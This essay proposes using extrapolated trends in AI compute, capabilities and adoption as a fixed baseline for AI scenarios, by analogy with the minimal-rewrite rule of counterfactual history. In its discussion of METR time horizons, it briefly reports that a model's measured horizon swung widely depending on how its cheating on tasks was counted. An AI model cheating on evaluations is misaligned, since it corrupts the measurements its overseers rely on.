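# Using extrapolated trends as the baseline for scenarios about AI's future

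## The minimal-rewrite rule and the proposal to apply it to the future

The minimal-rewrite rule is a principle of counterfactual history, which asks what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Under the rule, historians should change as little of the actual record as their question requires. People who write scenarios about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) could follow a similar rule, using measured trends in place of the historical record. They would extend trends in, for instance, the computing power companies use to train AI systems, what those systems can do, and how many people use them. They would then treat the resulting projection as fixed and explain every point at which their scenario departs from it.

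### Where the rule comes from

A counterfactual has two parts. The antecedent is the change ("if the assassin had missed") and the consequent is what supposedly follows from it ("there would have been no war in 1914"). Many historians reject counterfactuals. E. H. Carr called them parlour games, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out Carr's complaint in more detail: authors choose turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what comes next, and tend to reach the conclusion they already favoured. The usual reply is that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, because anyone who claims that one event caused another is also claiming, at least roughly, that without the first the second would probably have gone differently.

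The German sociologist Max Weber worked out the logic of this in a 1905 essay, now part of *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. The historian imagines one or a few of the actual causes of an event altered, and asks whether one would still expect the same result. Weber called the answer a judgement of "objective possibility" because it rests on knowledge, whereas someone who says that a train has possibly left the station already is admitting ignorance. A historian who says that a Persian victory at Marathon could have turned Greek culture towards rule by priests is relying on knowledge of the situation (the Greeks had their oracles and mystery cults, and the Persians used local religions as a means of control) and of how people generally behave in such situations. Weber thought it enough that Greek culture would have developed differently under most of the other conditions one could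 reasonably imagine alongside a Persian victory. He did not claim that the victory *must* have led to rule by priests.

The rule got its present name much later, when Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in a 1996 volume on world politics. Virmajoki (2020) discusses each criterion in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*. The third, "historical consistency" ("minimal-rewrite rule"), is to choose an antecedent that alters as few well-established historical facts as possible. The other five concern clarity, logic, agreement with theory, agreement with statistics, and whether the reasoning has implications that someone could test elsewhere.

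### A small change and a large one

The standard example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914. Lebow (2000) recounts in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* that the plot had already failed once that day. An accomplice of Gavrilo Princip had missed the archduke on the way to the city hall, and Princip was brooding over the failure when the archduke's car stopped in front of him, because the front of the procession had taken a wrong turn and had to back up. To imagine the archduke surviving, a historian only has to suppose that the procession kept to its planned route or halted after the first attempt. Levy adds that, before the event, the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed, and infers that a rewrite is better the more probable the imagined event was beforehand and the less probable the real one was.

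Suppose a historian wants to know whether the First World War depended on Russian weakness, and imagines that Russia had industrialised a century earlier. Presumably Russia's class structure and state finances would also have been different, and probably the outcomes of several wars. The neighbouring powers would have responded to a much stronger Russia for a hundred years. By 1914 there might be no alliance system of the kind that spread the war, and there is no particular reason to expect an Austrian archduke to be in Sarajevo that June. The historian meant to vary one cause but has changed much of European history. Levy makes the general point that a country's economic and political systems develop gradually, so whatever would have made them different would also have changed many other things, in ways nobody can trace.

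The rule's first purpose is to keep the consequences of a change traceable. In Lebow's summary, Weber's reason for it was that people become less predictable the more one disturbs their goals and circumstances. Zhao, in *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, explains this in terms of modularity, the degree to which one part of a system can change while the rest stays the same. Zhao gives the example of sauropod dinosaurs, which became gigantic through a long accumulation of changes in body shape, egg-laying and pressure from predators, so nobody can remove the gigantism and leave all of that in place. The philosopher Adrian Currie adds that the closer the imagined world is to the actual one, the more the historian can use what really happened to check claims about what would have happened.

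The rule also makes it harder for an author to arrange the outcome. Levy's phrase "counterfactuals of convenience" describes those that authors construct to support an interpretation or political view they already hold. An author who may change anything can reach any ending, so the reader learns only which ending the author wanted.

A small change at the start is not enough to prevent this, though. The historian Niall Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, even for a few weeks, continental Europe might have become something like today's European Union. The change is modest, but Lebow lists what else has to happen for that outcome: Germany defeats France and Russia, organises the continent so that other nations benefit, wins their acceptance, fights no further wars there, and turns into a liberal and peaceful country. Ferguson argues for almost none of this.

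Currie notices that the minimal-rewrite rule could restrict either the antecedent or the distance between antecedent and consequent. Currie doesn't think the ambiguity matters enormously, since authors mostly need outlandish antecedents to reach outlandish consequents. Ferguson's case and simple arithmetic both suggest that it matters more than that. Lebow imagines a world in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and develops a new musical style that keeps romanticism in check, which spares Europe its nationalism and both world wars. If each step in such a chain has a probability of 50 percent given the ones before it, a chain of five steps has a probability of about 3 percent and a chain of eight about 0.4 percent.

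The minimal-rewrite rule governs the change that a counterfactual starts with, but historians can still disagree about what would have followed from it. Lebow believes that the First World War would almost certainly not have occurred had the archduke survived. Levy contrasts this with the historian Paul Schroeder's argument that avoiding the war would have taken too many changes, all of them too difficult.

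### Lebow's objection, and miracles

Lebow follows the rule where possible, but finds that historians and social scientists have added requirements that are unrealistic and far too restrictive. Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. That excludes accidents, illness, bad weather and impulsive decisions, which are most of the ways history nearly went differently. The political scientist James Fearon wants causes that lie close in time and space to their effects. Others, including Tetlock and Belkin, want the steps connecting cause to effect to come from well-established theory. Lebow answers that international relations has no such theory, and that the most credible small changes, like an undelivered message, fall outside any theory of politics anyway.

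He also cautions that the nature of the changes matters more than their number, so several small, realistic changes can make a better counterfactual than a single unrealistic one. The same caution applies to judging a scenario by adding up its changes.

Lebow separates "plausible world" counterfactuals, which readers can believe might have happened, from "miracle" counterfactuals (Fearon's term), which need not be possible. The political scientist John Mueller's argument that the Cold War would have stayed cold without nuclear weapons is a miracle counterfactual, because removing the bomb from history would require changing a century of science and politics. The argument is still useful because it challenges the belief that the bomb kept the peace. Its weakness is that Mueller leaves the rest of the Cold War unchanged, including the Cuban missile crisis, and Lebow asks why Khrushchev would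 have bothered to send conventionally armed missiles to Cuba.

Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions*, goes further and argues that philosophers have worried too much about plausible starting points. If the aim is to find out what depended on what, the historian can stipulate the change, as if by surgical intervention, and move on to the harder job of tracing what follows. This seems right for explanation, but it is less useful for working out what is likely to happen, because stipulating a change gives no information about how probable it was. A scenario writer may have good reasons to stipulate something drastic, such as all AI research stopping tomorrow, but readers need to know that it is stipulated.

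### From counterfactuals to scenarios

An AI scenario describes how AI and its effects might develop over some future period, as a connected sequence of events. *AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a well-known example. A point forecast gives only a single value or date, such as the year in which AI systems will first complete a certain kind of task without help. *Imagination*, a chapter on scenario methods, similarly contrasts simple extrapolation, which follows one or two variables, with scenarios, which link many details, both numerical and non-numerical.

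Readers can later judge whether a point forecast was right, or at least how close it came. Scenario planners, according to *Comparing Political Futures*, say they make no prediction and only describe several futures, each possible depending on how the main driving forces behave. That position is reasonable, but it leaves readers with little to hold the author to.

A story's persuasiveness has little to do with its probability. Lebow describes a 1977 experiment in which the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people scenarios about the later lives of patients who had been through therapy. Those people rated the outcomes in the scenarios as more likely than a control group did, even when the researchers told everyone that the scenarios were entirely hypothetical.

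The kinship between scenarios and counterfactuals is not a new observation. Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues, in *Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives*, treat the two as one genre, concerned in one case with what might yet be and in the other with what might have been. If they are one genre, a discipline developed for the second might be of use in the first. Applied to AI, it would have three steps:

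1. Extrapolate the measured trends in computing power, capabilities and adoption over the period that the scenario covers. The resulting set of extended trends is the baseline (a close relative of what the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called a "surprise-free projection").
2. Hold the baseline fixed. Whatever the scenario does not deliberately change keeps the value that the trend gives it, however inconvenient that is for the plot.
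3. List every departure, meaning every point at which the scenario leaves the baseline, and give a reason for each.

Suppose a scenario has export controls slow the growth of computing power in 2028. The controls explain that departure from the trend. If AI capabilities in the same scenario also start to improve faster in 2028, that is a second departure, and the controls don't explain it. The author has to give another reason, such as better algorithms.

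### Trends and breaks in numbers

Many of the trends in question are roughly exponential, which means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. The most convenient way to describe such growth is by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at *Q*₀ and has a doubling time of *d* months, then after *t* months it stands at

*Q*(*t*) = *Q*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

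A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) in one year, about 10.8 in two years, and about 35 in three.

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a while and then shoots up, and it's hard to tell by eye whether the growth rate has increased or stayed the same. Analysts therefore tend to use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal *ratios*, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

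A trend break is a lasting change in the level or the growth rate of a series. If the quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles overnight and then grows at its old pace, its level has changed, and it stays 7 months ahead of the old trend. If its doubling time instead falls from 7 months to 4, its growth rate has changed, and it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. After two years it is about six times its baseline value, at a level the old trend would have reached 18 months later. A single high reading that the next few measurements don't confirm is noise.

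In a scenario, one sentence about what AI systems can do by a certain date can introduce a bend of this sort unnoticed, because few readers will work out the doubling time it implies. The historian also holds fixed things that actually happened, whereas the baseline for 2028 is a projection that may well turn out wrong. Does the minimal-rewrite rule carry over to the future under those conditions, and if so, can a reader catch an author who breaks it without saying so?

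## Whether a projected trend can stand in for the historical record

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, tried something close to this in the 1960s. They wrote "The Next Thirty-Three Years" for a commission that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had set up to think about the year 2000. The paper appeared in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the academy's journal, *Daedalus*, that collected the commission's early papers and discussions.

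### The surprise-free projection

Kahn and Wiener started from long-term trends that seemed likely to continue. They grouped thirteen of these into a "multifold trend", which included the growth of scientific knowledge, population, cities, affluence and the capacity for mass destruction. They also projected figures such as population, literacy and national product. They called the resulting projection "surprise-free", meaning that it seemed less surprising than any other *specific* possibility. This is a much weaker claim than saying it will probably come true.

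Kahn and Wiener distinguished their "surprise-free" projection from the economist's "naive" projection, which simply continues current tendencies. Theirs also took account of whatever evidence and theory affected expectations at the time. A naive projection of world population in 2000 came to about 7.2 billion, but Kahn and Wiener expected growth to slow in most countries and projected 6.4 billion. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the naive projection was about 17 percent too high and the surprise-free one about 4 percent. Judgement clearly helped in this case, but it can also lead two people to different projections from the same curve, which wouldn't happen if they both extended it by the same formula.

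They used the projection to build a "standard world", a more or less coherent and detailed picture of the year 2000 that combined the likeliest predictions. They also described eight "canonical variations" on it. Two describe a more integrated world, in which countries consult one another and control their arms, with one emphasizing stability and the other development. Three describe a more inward-looking world that is almost as peaceful and prosperous, and three describe a troubled and violent world, though without a large central war. Within each set of three, the variations differ in whether communism, democratic morale, or Europe and Japan are gaining or losing strength.

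The variations differ in their politics, but in all of them the economies of the ten major powers grow roughly as projected. Kahn and Wiener noted that one might expect an integrated world to grow faster than one in disarray. They called this reasonable but not inevitable, and did not adjust the figures. They therefore held the trend lines fixed and varied the politics, which is nearly the procedure proposed for AI scenarios. Zhao's point about modularity applies here too, because it's hard to believe that a violent world would trade and invest as much as a peaceful one.

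Kahn and Wiener wrote that over such a long period, often no course of events looks much more likely than another, so forecasters must choose almost arbitrarily and to some extent "make up" their predictions. They thought sceptical readers might find the projection "useful chiefly as a norm for comparison and disagreement".

They also knew how much such a norm leaves out. They considered what a surprise-free projection might have looked like in 1900 or 1933, then listed what followed: two world wars, the Great Depression, the fall of five dynasties, fascism, decolonisation and the Cold War. Probably nobody would have predicted most of it. Yet their own projection for 1967 to 2000 excluded such events. It ruled out Chinese economic growth of 10 percent a year, which is roughly what happened from the end of the 1970s. They also assumed few and minor border changes among the older nations, and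 their table of the world in 2000 has entries for the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. The first three no longer existed by then, and Yugoslavia had lost most of its republics.

But the figure for total population was only 4 percent off. A projection of one slow-moving series can be accurate even when the political world around it changes radically, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the rest of the forecast.

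### How far the two kinds of story are alike

In *Project hindsight*, Clark, Booth and colleagues (2007) named the genre that includes both scenarios and counterfactuals "modal narratives", because such stories explore what is possible, necessary or contingent. Booth and colleagues later used the idea to criticise the literature on scenarios. They think its writers have tended to avoid discussing their own assumptions about causation and possibility. Historians who use counterfactuals have had less chance to avoid that discussion, since so many of their colleagues reject the method.

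The political scientist Steven Weber had already connected counterfactuals with scenarios in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", a chapter in Tetlock and Belkin's 1996 volume. He was less interested in using counterfactuals to test theories than in using them, like scenarios, to unsettle assumptions that experts had stopped noticing. A strict limit on departures from the historical record could hinder this, because a remote possibility may be the one that makes an expert reconsider.

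The most detailed comparison comes from Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman (2021), in *Looking backward to the future*. They pair forecasting with what they call "recasting". A forecaster asks what would follow if electric cars became more abundant. Someone who recasts asks what would have followed if electric cars had become the dominant form of transport long ago. Both reason from a supposed change to a range of possible consequences. Bendor and colleagues also object to contrasting an "open" future with a "fixed" past, a habit the philosopher David Lewis described. They want people to treat the past as open too, because things could have gone otherwise.

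This seems right about the reasoning that leads from a change to its consequences, but it doesn't settle whether the minimal-rewrite rule carries over, because the rule also needs a baseline for the change to depart from. Even if the past could have gone differently, only one version of it happened, and historians can look up much of it. No such record exists yet for the share of companies that will be using AI in 2030.

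### A fact and a hypothesis

In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman describes knowing how things turned out as the historian's particular privilege. A scenario writer has only a hypothesis, usually a loose one. The United States had a national product of about $692 billion in 1965. Kahn and Wiener's range of reasonable uncertainty for the year 2000 ran from less than $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, or roughly 2 to 5 percent growth a year. A baseline that wide accommodates very different economies, so few scenarios would count as departures from it. If the baseline were a single line, nearly every scenario would count as a departure, including those that merely guess a slightly different growth rate.

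The historical record gives historians evidence about how people and institutions behave. It also gives them a common reference point, so two historians who disagree about 1914 can still agree on what a counterfactual has changed. A projection adds no evidence beyond the data and assumptions that went into it, but it can still be a common reference point if people agree to use it and record when it was made. The date matters because next year's data will change the projection, and a scenario that looked bold when it was written may then look ordinary.

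Even an agreed baseline holds only under certain conditions, and readers forget them. In the commission's discussions, the oceanographer Roger Revelle recalled an official 1935 projection that the American population would be 165 million in 1990. The population had already reached 190 million by 1965. The man in charge of the work had pointed out that the figure assumed the low birth rates of the 1930s would continue, but according to Revelle, everybody accepted the prediction and ignored the condition.

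In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper argues against the idea that history follows laws of development. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is only something that has been going on at a particular place and time. To explain why a thread broke, for example, we need a law (threads of this structure break under more than one pound) and the conditions of the case (this is such a thread, and somebody hung two pounds on it). Explaining a trend also requires both, and the trend lasts only as long as the conditions do. In the excerpt reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Popper adds that these conditions may themselves be trends. The computing power used to train AI systems, for example, can grow quickly while investment grows quickly, and investment depends in turn on what investors expect to earn.

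Popper's argument is decisive against anyone who treats a trend as a law, but the baseline doesn't need laws. It can list each trend with the condition it depends on ("training compute keeps growing at this rate as long as companies can finance it"), and a writer whose scenario departs from the trend can then say which condition failed. This is arguably better than a bare list of growth rates, because it shows writers what would count as a good reason to depart from a trend.

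People can also react to a projection and change the outcome, whereas nothing a historian writes about 1914 will alter what happened then. Fred Iklé, who took part in the same discussions in Daedalus, mentioned a central banker who makes the market fall by predicting that it will, and people who predict a population explosion and then work to prevent it. People who run or regulate AI companies read AI scenarios, so their reactions could well have similar effects. The rule can accommodate much of this. If a forecast alarms a government into restricting computing power, the author can list the restriction with the other departures. Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to handle. If companies invest partly because a published trend leads them to expect growth, the trend will look sturdier than it is, and no one will find that out until the companies stop believing it.

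### The same data, several projections

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a deeper difficulty in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green if we project "green", but blue if we project "grue". The observations fit both equally well, so saying that valid predictions continue past regularities doesn't help unless we can also say which regularities.

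A grue-like trend for AI is easy to build. "The length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 7 months" and "it doubles every 7 months until the end of next year and every 4 months after that" fit every measurement so far equally well. The second looks contrived, but not because of anything in the data.

Goodman's own answer was that we should prefer "entrenched" words, which have a history of successful use in predictions, to newcomers like "grue". The equivalent for a baseline would be to use only the kinds of curve that analysts already use for similar data. This rules out the contrived curves but still leaves several accepted ones.

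Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another grows at almost the same pace at first but follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000. After five years, the first is at 32 and the second at about 31. Ordinary measurement error could hide that gap, so nobody could tell from the data up to then which of these two familiar shapes a quantity was following. After ten years, they are at 1,024 and about 506, and after fifteen, at 32,768 and about 970.

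The choice of period causes a similar problem. A Hudson Institute essay on extrapolation gives the example of a country whose economy grew by 2 percent a year for a long time and then by 6 percent a year for the past decade. Over the next twenty years, the economy would grow by about half if the long trend continued, but more than triple if the recent one did. The essay recommends investigating why growth sped up, since the fast decade might be an aberration, a period of catching up, or a lasting increase in the country's dynamism. Even so, according to the essay, analysts can usually rationalise whichever period they choose.

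So the data alone don't determine the baseline. Its author also has to choose a curve and a period. Authors who choose them only after working out a scenario's plot can make almost any story look like a continuation of the trend, which is a numerical version of the historian's "counterfactual of convenience." The best protection is probably to fix the baseline before anyone writes a scenario and use it for several scenarios with different endings. An author can still argue for the S-curve, but has to do so openly.

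### One world or a bundle of lines

The events in the historical record are consistent with one another, because they all happened. A historian who changes the archduke's route and leaves the rest of June 1914 alone can assume that those other events fit together. Projected trends may conflict, because analysts usually fit them one at a time. Some can't continue together for long; a company's spending, for example, can't outgrow its income forever.

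However, historians lose the guarantee of consistency as soon as they change anything, as Mueller did by removing nuclear weapons but keeping the Cuban missile crisis. They have to check whether the altered world is consistent, and anyone who projects a baseline can check it the same way. Kahn and Wiener attempted this when they moved from separate projections to a standard world. The task is easier in one respect for AI scenarios, since most cover a few years rather than Kahn and Wiener's thirty-three, and trends that would eventually conflict may not have time to do so.

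### The pull of the familiar

Some of the literature would criticize a rule of few departures. *Futures Literacy through Narrative*, by Liveley, Slocombe and Spiers, discusses a principle that the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan described in 1980 and called "minimal departure". Readers assume that a fictional world resembles their own until the text tells them otherwise, so a novel doesn't have to mention that its characters have two legs. Liveley and colleagues believe that we imagine the future in the same way, and they count this as a cognitive bias because it fills the future with present concerns. *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (Virmajoki, 2022) quotes a similar complaint from Raskin and Swart, who use the term "continuity bias" for their finding that global scenarios tend to unfold gradually from current trends and so play down the chance of a sharp break.

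Applied to the future, the minimal-rewrite rule is partly this bias in written form, but staying close to a trend is different from staying close to the present. If the length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every 7 months, a scenario in which the systems of three years from now resemble today's is far from the baseline. Readers who assume that the future will be like the present would need to explain why growth stops. For fast-growing quantities, then, the rule counteracts the bias that worries Liveley and colleagues. It does less to counteract the one that worries Raskin and Swart, since a sharp break still requires an explanation.

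Virmajoki worries about possibilities that nobody has thought of. At the end of the nineteenth century, some physicists expected only piecemeal progress in their field, but relativity and quantum theory followed within a few decades. Virmajoki borrows an argument from the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford, who points out that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they knew while the same evidence supported a radically different one that no one had yet conceived. If the future of AI depends on such ideas, no author can include them in a list of departures from the trend. An author can still set aside some probability for them, because estimating how likely a trend is to break doesn't require knowing what will break it.

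### Fewest departures and most probable

Suppose a baseline contains ten trends, each with an independent 80 percent chance of holding for five years. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. A scenario that assumes all ten trends hold therefore has about an 89 percent chance of being wrong about at least one of them, even though each trend on its own is likely to hold.

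The full distribution shows something less obvious.

| Trends that break | Number of combinations | Probability of each combination | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 10 | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.2% | 20.1% |
| 4 or more | 848 | 0.04% or less | 12.1% |

The most likely number of breaks is two, but 45 pairs of trends could break, and each pair has a probability of less than 1 percent. A world in which no trend breaks is four times as probable as one in which only a particular trend breaks, and sixteen times as probable as one in which only a particular pair does.

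Kahn and Wiener said that the surprise-free projection was less surprising than any other specific possibility, but also that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three-year period failed to produce many political and technological surprises. The table shows how both can be true. Each particular set of surprises is unlikely, but there are so many possible sets that one of them will probably occur. If trends kept breaking at the rate in the example, the chance that all ten would last thirty-three years would be less than one in a million.

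If ten trends are independent and each has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is about 11 percent. But trends in computing power, spending and capabilities share many of their causes, so they will tend to hold or break together. If all ten depended on one condition, the chance that all of them hold would be 80 percent. The true figure for a set of AI trends probably lies between 11 and 80 percent, and the 80 percent for each trend is itself only an assumption. If each trend had a 95 percent chance instead, ten independent trends would all hold about 60 percent of the time.

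Historians use the minimal-rewrite rule to keep a change small enough to trace, not to find the most probable past, since they already know the change didn't happen. In a scenario, the arithmetic doesn't support concluding that the version with the fewest changes is what will probably happen. A critic who rejects a scenario merely because it contains two departures has misunderstood the odds, but can fairly ask why it contains those two in particular.

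### What the rule can still do

Two authors who disagree about AI might share a baseline in which some measure of capability doubles every 7 months. One thinks that AI systems will take over much of AI research in 2028 and that the doubling time will fall to 4 months. The other thinks that investors will stop paying for larger data centres that year and that the doubling time will rise to 12 months. Two years after the change, their forecasts differ by a factor of 16. The baseline lets them see that they both expect the trend to break in 2028, in opposite directions and for different reasons, so they can argue about those reasons when they might otherwise have argued about whether AI is overhyped. Someone who thinks that 7 months was the wrong figure can raise that as a separate objection.

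A baseline shared by two authors is what Kahn and Wiener meant by a norm for comparison and disagreement. It works even if it turns out to be wrong, because the authors only need to measure from the same baseline.

The rule also requires anyone who departs from the baseline to explain why. This convention is practical because whoever writes the baseline explains once, for everyone, what each trend depends on, and scenario writers then have to explain only what they change. One could still call it arbitrary, because if Popper is right, a trend that continues needs an explanation just as much as one that stops. Ten more years of exponential growth in computing power, for example, would take an enormous number of new chip factories and power stations. The convention stops making sense when people already know that a condition is about to fail. If a trend depends on a supply of chips that a signed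 law will cut off next year, anyone who extends the trend past that point has to explain why.

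## Choosing the trends and drawing the baseline

Drawing a baseline requires choosing which quantities to extrapolate, how to measure them, how many years of data to use, what kind of curve to fit, and how far a value can be from the curve before it counts as a departure. The choice of years alone can change a two-year projection of AI capabilities by a factor of more than twenty.

### Computing power

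In most AI scenarios, companies buy more computing power ("compute"), train better systems with it, and sell those systems to more people. A baseline therefore needs at least one data series each for compute, capabilities and adoption. Ideally, an outside organisation publishes each series regularly so readers can check the numbers.

For compute, that organisation is usually the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, the compute used to train a leading language model has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An author who writes that compute "stays on trend" could mean any of these. If the trends continued for three years, training compute would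 be about 125 times as large, while the computing power sold each quarter would be only about 16 times as large.

The figures fit together to some extent. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year, so a budget that grows 3.5-fold in a year buys about 5.2 times as much compute (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured growth in training compute. Quick calculations like this can reveal inconsistent trends in a baseline.

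Chips also differ in what they are good for. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A scenario about how many AI agents a company can run at once should probably start from the faster-growing series.

### Capabilities

Capability has no natural unit. The two series that try to supply one are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

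*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do software tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon reflects how hard tasks are for people, and an agent usually finishes the same task several times faster.

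METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which can rank models differently from the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's data, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, at 6.4 hours and 90 minutes. Across recent models, the 80% horizon is a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, although both have grown at a similar pace. Switching from one to the other halfway through a scenario could add or remove a year of progress without anyone noticing.

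Measurement has become harder as the models have improved. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that results above that length are unreliable. Results can also depend heavily on how cheating is counted. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. If horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures is about 18 months of progress. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

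METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the suite now has longer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand but agrees with the earlier data. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours in April. At METR's earlier estimate of one doubling every 129 days, five more months would bring that to about 40 hours, or one working week.

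A time horizon of a week does not mean that an AI system can do a week of an employee's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people METR timed knew as little about the surrounding project as a new hire would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A scenario can still use the horizon as a baseline, but a horizon of a month would not by itself show that AI can take over month-long projects.

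The Epoch Capabilities Index has a broader base. Any single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), depends on overlap: some models have taken both an older and a newer test, so their scores show how much harder the newer one is. The statistics come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version of it, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

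*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties at once puts every model on one scale, even models that never took the same test.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As on a temperature scale, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't, so a model at 160 isn't "a third better" than one at 120. Scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026 and 169 in November, presumably because more results had come in. Any baseline that uses the index should therefore include the date of the scores.

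### How much of the past to use

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months over the previous six years. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year. When METR re-estimated the trend in January 2026, the doubling time depended heavily on which models it included. The table applies the three doubling times from that re-estimate to a system that starts with a 40-hour horizon.

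| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 13-fold | 530 hours (about 13 working weeks) |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 48-fold | 1,900 hours (about a working year) |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 290-fold | 12,000 hours (about six working years) |

All three rows continue "the METR trend", which is why authors should fix the window before they work out a plot.

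The short window contains few models, and it may also overstate the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models were passing through that easy range in 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But the easy range can't explain why the pace held up afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling about every 97 days.

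New tasks can shift the trend as well. When METR revised its task suite, its doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. Partly because of this revision, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, cut its own doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Epoch AI fits separate lines to Epoch Capabilities Index scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the others. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the data at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before the split and 15 after. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5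 in June 2026 rises about 11 points a year.

The window makes much less difference for training compute. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and 5-fold a year since 2020. After four years, the faster rate gives a projection only 1.7 times as large.

Popper's point that a trend lasts as long as its conditions do is probably the best guide to choosing a window, which should cover the period in which the present conditions have held. For AI capabilities, that favours starting no earlier than 2023. Late 2024 also has a good case, because companies then began to rely much more on reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts problems and the successful attempts shape its later behaviour). The same reasoning is also a argument against extending the fast trend too far. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress will likely slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement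 learning takes up a sizable share of the compute budget and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. As of November 2026, METR's reported doubling time showed no such slowdown. A sensible baseline uses the window since 2023 and notes that a return to the old 7-month doubling time is the main alternative.

### What to hold constant

An extrapolation always holds something constant. Suppose the best AI systems have a 40-hour horizon that doubles three times a year. If the *level* stays constant, the horizon is still 40 hours after two years. If the *growth rate* stays constant, the horizon doubles six times and reaches 2,560 hours. If the *acceleration* stays constant, the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose it has been rising steadily, by one doubling a year every year. The horizon then doubles eight times and reaches 10,240 hours.

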